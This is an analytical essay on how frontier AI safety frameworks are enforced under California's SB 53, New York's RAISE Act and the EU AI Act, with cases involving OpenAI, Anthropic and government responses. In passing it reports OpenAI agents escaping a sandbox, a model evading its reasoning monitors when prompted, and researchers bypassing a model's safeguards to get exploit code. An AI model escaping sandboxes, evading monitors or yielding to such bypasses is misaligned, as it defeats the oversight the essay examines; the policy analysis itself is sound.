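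Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Failure to comply with the framework is itself a violation under the penalty clause, so the attorney general does not have to show that anyone read the framework, that customers cared about it or that the breach hurt anyone. If a developer promises to test every model for hacking abilities and then releases one untested, the attorney general could sue immediately. But a vague promise, such as one to use "appropriate" safeguards, gives a court little to enforce.

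Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They do not need anyone's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

The law does not make clear which version of its framework a developer must follow during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a developer drops a required test on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The developer could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of the release. The attorney general could answer that the law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old version still applied on 2 March. The attorney general's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could excuse a breach with a change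 that nobody outside the company had seen.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Ordinary deception law does not usually excuse honest mistakes, so an enforcer may sometimes prefer to use it.

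With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments done under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of risks from internal use.

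Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face might not meet the definition of such an incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one requires a model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did escape their sandbox, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so.

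Only the attorney general can collect the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. SB 53 does not require audits or provide inspectors, so his best evidence may come from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these employees if they report a violation to him.

SB 53 gives private people no right to sue, but they may be able to sue over a violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 preserves people's other legal remedies, and a violation could count as an unlawful practice under that law. Few users could show the loss of money or property that such a claim requires.

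### New York and the European Union

New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Developers' duties under the law begin on 1 January 2027, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) instead dates the law's effect to the opening of a registration website in November.

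The original version was tougher. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Legislators removed the ban and the audits, reduced the penalties and copied most of California's wording. They also removed the protections for employees who report safety concerns, which California has kept.

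New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, according to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement about its ownership and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can make rules, possibly including further reporting requirements. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

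The European Union first passed a law with binding duties and then helped the industry work out the details. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

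A company that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and might take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties, but must show by other means that it meets them and can expect more questions.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks, restrict models on the European market or withdraw them, and impose fines. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that had ignored its own framework would struggle to show that it had properly assessed and reduced its risks, as the Act requires.

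| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the duties apply |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
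| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a financial regulator | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million. To reach the same sum, California would have to prove 600 violations that each deserved the full penalty.

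### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has already led to a dispute about what SB 53 requires. It covers the same four categories of risk as the European Code: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For three of them, it describes tiers of model capability from 1 to 3.

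In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that had earlier challenged Google and xAI, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

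OpenAI is plainly a large frontier developer, and the framework is clearly the relevant document because OpenAI writes in it that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Californian law. The dispute is about what the company promised in the framework and whether it kept those promises.

Under its framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is a weaker commitment than the one Forlini describes, which is a promise to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", so it almost certainly did not break a promise by not assigning one.

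Another sentence in OpenAI's framework makes a firmer commitment. It says that when OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". If OpenAI released Astra without reviewing them, it did not comply with its framework. If it did review them, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results.

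The developer has a good explanation for omitting the "Tier 3" label for cyberattacks. It rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and that rating covers the same abilities as Tier 3. Readers of the system card therefore got the important information, and SB 53 does not require any particular label. A court might see the omission as a technical violation at most.

Loss of control is a bigger problem for OpenAI. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess this risk, so a rating under it cannot substitute for a tier. The lowest tier covers models that deceive people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try, so it is reasonable to ask which tier Astra belongs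 in.

OpenAI could answer that most of its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory too, so using them was not yet practicable. This might excuse a missing tier, but it is a weaker excuse for having no assessment at all, because OpenAI also states in the framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of this kind of harm. OpenAI published some relevant test results for Astra, and a court would have to decide whether these amounted to a summary of that estimate. Based on the published documents, loss of control looks like the Midas Project's strongest allegation.

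OpenAI's statement that it is confident of its compliance could violate SB 53 if the statement is materially misleading. OpenAI would probably have a defence, since the framework's wording gives it a reasonable argument.

The penalties would be small. At up to $1 million per violation, the maximum would be $3 million if a court found one violation for each of the three releases, or $9 million if it counted each of the three categories with tiers separately for each release. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can ask a court to decide, and the caption of his November lawsuit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

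### Two frameworks for one company

The governance framework omits more than the promise to halt development of a Critical model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to work with outsiders to test its models, whereas in the governance framework OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The governance framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use.

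If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the governance framework, the company could break its promise to halt development without violating the duty to comply. OpenAI had reason to notice this difference, because in February the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as binding when it alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, which the group said should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. According to Fortune, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it required these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Gallagher adds that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

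Three months later OpenAI published the separate document. The dispute may not have been the reason, since Europe also required a public summary, and a company may reasonably want one document for regulators and another in which it can experiment. But the separation puts OpenAI's most demanding promises in the document with less legal force.

Bonta could still argue that SB 53 covers both. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The company would reply that the law requires each developer to publish one framework, and that it has clearly identified which document that is. This reply seems slightly better, since developers need to know which text they can be fined for breaking.

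Even if OpenAI is right, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to the Preparedness Framework, because the ban covers any document. If OpenAI secretly stopped following the framework but left it on its website, Bonta could sue the company for creating a false impression.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI also has safety obligations that it accepted in exchange for two state attorneys general not opposing its restructuring. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and either could have tried to stop the change. In October they agreed not to object, on conditions.

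The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained. One is that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. Another bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions.

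The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with several features that a safety framework lacks:

- California states that it is relying on what OpenAI told it, so OpenAI could hardly claim later that nobody did.
- OpenAI's signatory confirms that he has the authority to bind it.
- The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes.
- Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

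OpenAI must also notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, and give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. This gives the attorney general time to object, whereas a developer can change its framework first and explain the change afterward.

Normally, no one can release a company from a promise to the public on everybody's behalf. Delaware's role also helps with this problem, because under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is elected by only one small state, but she can negotiate on the beneficiaries' behalf.

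The agreements mostly settle who makes decisions and what they may consider, and contain no capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release but may choose not to. There is some evidence that it uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Musk's case against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, according to Not For Private Gain. The group found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

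OpenAI has met at least one deadline in the Californian agreement. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is highly critical of the company, calls this the bare minimum and notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

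Few developers will need this kind of permission. OpenAI accepted the conditions because it was a charity that wanted to restructure and needed the two states' permission. The states have no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

### The incentive to promise less

The main objection to SB 53 is that it rewards developers for promising less. Suppose one developer makes 20 precise promises and another makes two, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The first developer can expect one violation a year and the second can expect one every ten years, although the first may well be the safer company. A developer that promises only "appropriate" measures can expect almost no violations.

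Critics also complain that a $1 million penalty is too small to deter a large company. Even a penalty that small could scare companies into vagueness, because leaving a promise out of a legal document costs almost nothing, while delaying a model to keep one may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits for reasons besides the fine, such as having to hand over internal messages.

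Some evidence suggests that developers have responded in this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so hostility to the law is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's governance framework followed in May.

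This shows that two leading companies chose to put their firmest promises outside the document that the law most clearly binds them to follow. It is weaker evidence that the law made them less careful. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. But it had already given the state a different document, so the duty to comply can hardly explain the change, and Anthropic gave other reasons, including competition. OpenAI kept its promise to halt in the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical. Without SB 53, both companies might have had the same voluntary policies and no legal document.

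The most direct remedy is for the law to set minimum content for frameworks. SB 53 already requires them to cover certain subjects, including model security and internal use, but it sets no minimum level of protection for any of them. The European Code requires more of its signatories, who must define measurable tiers for each of the four main risks and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in Europe. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the AI Office could ask whether the full version does.

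Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes that governments also set the thresholds. Regulators would describe each level of danger with examples, such as a model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, and decide what had to happen at each level. A developer could not release a model at the third level without suitable safeguards. If it expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next tests, it would have to add safeguards or stop developing the model.

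Ayobami draws on the testing of American banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios to show that they could survive a downturn. Afterwards the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate the results. In the same way, a regulator could specify which capabilities make an AI model dangerous and let developers design many of the tests. Two companies with equally capable models could then no longer reach opposite conclusions just because they defined danger differently.

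If regulators set the thresholds, they might choose the wrong ones and be slow to correct them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found their own thresholds hard to apply, even though they have far more information than a government does. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards.

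Gallagher accepts part of this and proposes that an independent body write the standards, instead of legislators or developers. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could revise its standards much faster than a legislature. It would also make audits more useful. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass it, because the framework is so easy to satisfy. The body would need protection from industry influence, since many of the people who understand these models work for the developers.

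Comparing developers is an easier remedy, and SB 53 helps by requiring every large developer to address the same ten subjects. A hospital or an insurer can compare two frameworks and ask why one company tests something that another ignores. That gives a company some reason to promise more than its competitors. But outsiders were already comparing frameworks before the law took effect, and Stelling and colleagues still gave the typical developer a score of only 18%. Comparison probably works best on companies that have written almost nothing, because it embarrasses them.

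Each of these remedies would be more effective if the penalties for breaking a promise were larger. But raising penalties alone could make matters worse, because a $100 million fine for breaking a self-written rule would give companies a much stronger reason not to write one. Legislators would first need to set minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could strengthen, replace or abolish these state laws. Federal law overrides (or "pre-empts") conflicting state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

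The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. On 11 December 2025, it issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Cooley advised companies in March to keep complying with both states' laws until Congress or the courts act.

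On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed that advice, American developers' frameworks would be voluntary again, except where the developers have duties in Europe.

Other proposals would replace the state laws with a federal one. By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act. Around the same time, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on what the state laws have in common, with a stronger role for CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would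 adopt rules from California, New York and Illinois (the Illinois law takes effect in 2027). A national version of SB 53 would spare developers from following several slightly different laws. But unless Congress also set minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain, it would also give developers nationwide the incentive to promise less.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and circulated the confidential text in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

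A power to block a model would go beyond SB 53, which lets California fine a developer for breaking its rules but does not say when a model is too dangerous to release. However, "imminent" is a demanding standard, because a model that could help someone design a biological weapon might be extremely dangerous even if no one could show that an attack was close.

Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company admitted that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A narrow clause might displace only state laws that require safety frameworks, such as SB 53, and leave consumer protection and negligence law alone, while a broad clause covering any state law "relating to" the safety of AI models might also block cases like Bonta's lawsuit over OpenAI's public statements.

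Congress used similar words for airlines in 1978, when it barred states from enforcing laws relating to their "rates, routes, or services". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this prevented states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. But in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court let passengers sue an airline for breaking the terms of its frequent-flyer programme, because they were enforcing what the airline itself had agreed to. If Congress used such words for AI, a hospital with a developer's safety promises in its contract could probably still enforce them. California might also be able to enforce its agreement with OpenAI, though this is less certain because California is a state.

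## When a public authority can act on a developer's word

Officials who have to respond to a dangerous new AI model usually cannot wait for Congress. At first, much of what they know about the model comes from the company that made it. How much evidence they need beyond the company's word depends on what they intend to do.

### Warnings, defences, purchases and approvals

Officials can issue a warning without being sure that the developer is right, because a warning takes little effort to issue and is easy to withdraw. Specific wording is the most important condition for reasonable reliance here, because people who are told only that something is wrong cannot do much about it.

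Preparing defences takes months. If a developer announces that it is holding back a model that is good at hacking, a bank regulator may rely on the delay to get banks to repair their software. The regulator mainly needs the developer to keep to its plan or give early notice of a change.

A government that buys a model can write the developer's promises into the contract and cancel it if the developer breaks them. A breach has to have consequences for the developer, and a large buyer can usually impose them itself.

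A public authority needs the most evidence when it approves a release, because it is vouching for the model to people who cannot check it. Its own staff, or outsiders it has chosen, must verify the developer's claims.

Officials can act on a developer's alarming statement with much weaker evidence than they need for a reassuring one. Suppose a warning would cost banks $10 million in staff time and prevent $10 billion in damage if the developer's claim is true. The warning is worth giving if the claim has more than one chance in 1,000 of being true. Now suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits but cause $100 billion in damage if the developer's assurances are false. Officials should approve the release only if the assurances have less than a 1% chance of being false. They should also remember that a company that calls its own model dangerously capable is advertising it.

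### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model was available to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

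Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior American officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

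The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published its own results after the announcement. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

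These results support Anthropic's general claim that the model was a large advance. They do not confirm the thousands of vulnerabilities, which the makers of the affected software have to check one by one. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

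Bessent and Powell did not need to know whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Asking banks to check their defences would have been sensible either way, since the institute recommended basic measures like installing security updates promptly. A regulator deciding whether the model was safe to release would have needed a much better answer to that question.

Anyone preparing defences also needed to know how long the restriction would last, but Anthropic had not set a date. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 2 June, extended access to about 150 more organisations and reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with strong safeguards. The release did not break a promise, but a bank that had planned on a year to repair its systems would have had only 63 days from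 the first announcement before it had to depend on those safeguards.

### The executive order and the export controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order does not mention Anthropic or Mythos, but its connection to them is fairly clear. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks before the end of June, which would mean the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) also note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the order followed greater attention to frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities.

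In the order's text, as the White House published it, Trump told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

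- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Officials completed the framework but did not publish it. It lets the government test a model itself, which is better verification than most developers' own frameworks offer. But outsiders cannot see what a developer commits to by joining, or what the government will do if a model's test results are alarming. A hospital or a state regulator therefore has no basis for treating a completed review as a sign that a model is safe.

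Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out. Nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or other permission before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

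Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise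 describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

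That was in effect an approval, and the government was right to test the safeguards before giving it. The government also seems to have taken Anthropic's promises into account. In a letter of 26 June allowing limited use of Mythos 5, Lutnick cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments: earlier government access to some models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It did not say how many days of access it would give or how soon it would report a jailbreak.

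Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He has a point, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic must keep its four commitments for the controls to stay off, and other developers cannot tell from this episode what they would have to do to avoid similar treatment.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

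In December officials acted on a discovery by AI developers rather than a promise from them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public.

The government issued the first public warning on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of the older ones. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).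 Anthropic, OpenAI and six other large technology companies supported the faster move the same day.

The officials specified the remedy, which network operators needed most, but did not name the affected systems. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer methods, so readers could not tell whether the NSA meant that attack. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

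On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists about a discovery concerning encryption algorithms now in use. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and added that it was unrelated to Anthropic's research from that week and posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

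Anthropic and OpenAI described their findings on 5 December. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they confirmed that the findings did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

Without the agencies, the public would have had to take two companies' word that the weaknesses were real but not urgent. The NSA and the NCSC have the expertise to judge those claims and do not sell AI models. They can also see details that would be dangerous to publish.

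The strength of such a confirmation depends on how the agency reached it. Some attacks are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's account of earlier discoveries, explains that when Anthropic's model broke a weakened version of a signature scheme called HAWK, anyone with the code could run it and see whether it recovered the secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right claim.

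Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had tested the discovery, which it had learned of from its American partner through classified channels. If a careful agency wrongly confirmed one false finding in ten, two agencies checking independently would both confirm only one in 100. If the second agency accepted the first one's analysis, both would still confirm one in ten. The British statement is therefore good evidence, but it may not be a second independent test.

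The confirmation also covers only the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027 and to strengthen safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks. The NSA's and the NCSC's statements about the mathematics do not make the companies more likely to keep those promises.

Both governments could act without relying heavily on the companies, because they already had reasons to replace the old cryptography. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A government buyer could refuse such equipment even if the new discovery turned out to be minor. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which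 organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines "aren't optional".

### What the law requires of officials

An official who relies on a company's statement when using legal power usually has to be able to justify the decision in court. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored important evidence or did not explain its reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the federal road safety agency for dropping a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering whether to require airbags alone.

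An agency can rely on a company's data under this rule. Medicines regulators do so constantly, but they can demand the underlying results and inspect the trial sites. If an agency approved an AI model because the developer called its safeguards sufficient in the system card, and ignored contrary results from outside tests, it would probably lose a legal challenge.

English law has a similar requirement. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation. Lord Diplock said a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. If an AI model is close to a dangerous threshold and a government institute could test it, reading the developer's own summary would hardly be a reasonable step.

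These duties are weakest in national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the June order to Anthropic, the reasons for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Congress exempted decisions under that law from most of the ordinary rules on explaining and reviewing agency action, so Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the order as arbitrary. The article also explains that the department could require a licence so soon after Trump's order had disclaimed licensing because the disclaimer limited only what its own section of that order authorised.

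The law also limits how far an authority can let a private body decide for it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set binding wages and hours for other producers. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission made the decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same approach to a private company that helps run telephone subsidies. In Europe, the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 stopped an authority from giving wide discretion to private bodies that managed a scrap metal fund.

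An agency could therefore ask METR to test a model and recommend what to do, provided the agency made the decision. A rule that let three leading developers set the thresholds for all their competitors would look much more like the coal case. An agency that incorporated one developer's framework, such as Anthropic's, by reference into a federal regulation would also have to choose a version, because the reference covers only the edition the government approved. If the developer later revised its framework, the regulation would not change.

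In English law, the doctrine of legitimate expectation can make a promise binding without a contract, but it applies to public authorities. A court can hold an authority to a clear and unqualified promise if breaking it would be an abuse of power. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved into a new home after her health authority promised she could live there for as long as she chose. The authority later decided to close the home. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that no public interest justified breaking the promise.

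This doctrine covers only the misuse of public power, so it gives nobody a claim against a developer that breaks its framework. People have to rely on contract, consumer law or negligence instead. Courts can review a private body in this way if it performs a public function. The Court of Appeal held this in 1986 in *Datafin*, a case about the panel that policed British takeovers, which then had no statutory power. An industry body that decided which companies' models could be released might qualify, but a company making rules for itself would not.

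The doctrine could even leave a careless government worse off. Suppose a British minister promised in writing not to restrict any model whose developer followed its own framework. A developer might be able to hold the minister to that promise, though courts allow governments considerable freedom on security. If the developer then weakened its framework, the minister could not use the same doctrine against the company. The American order avoids this problem by stating that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

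### Turning an offer into a binding decision

Competition and consumer authorities have long been able to make a company's offer binding. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can accept commitments from a company it suspects of breaking competition law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does something similar with consent orders.

| | European commitment decision | FTC consent order |
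|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Commission sets out its concerns and the company offers commitments | The company negotiates an order with FTC staff, and the commissioners vote on it |
| Outside comment | At least one month | Usually 30 days |
| Binding act | A formal decision, often for a fixed period | A final order, often for 20 years |
| Monitoring | Company reports and sometimes an independent trustee | Company reports and, in many privacy cases, outside assessments |
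| Penalty for breach | Up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover | More than $50,000 per violation |

In both systems the company can settle without admitting that it broke the law. If it later breaks its commitments, the authority can punish the breach without proving the original accusation.

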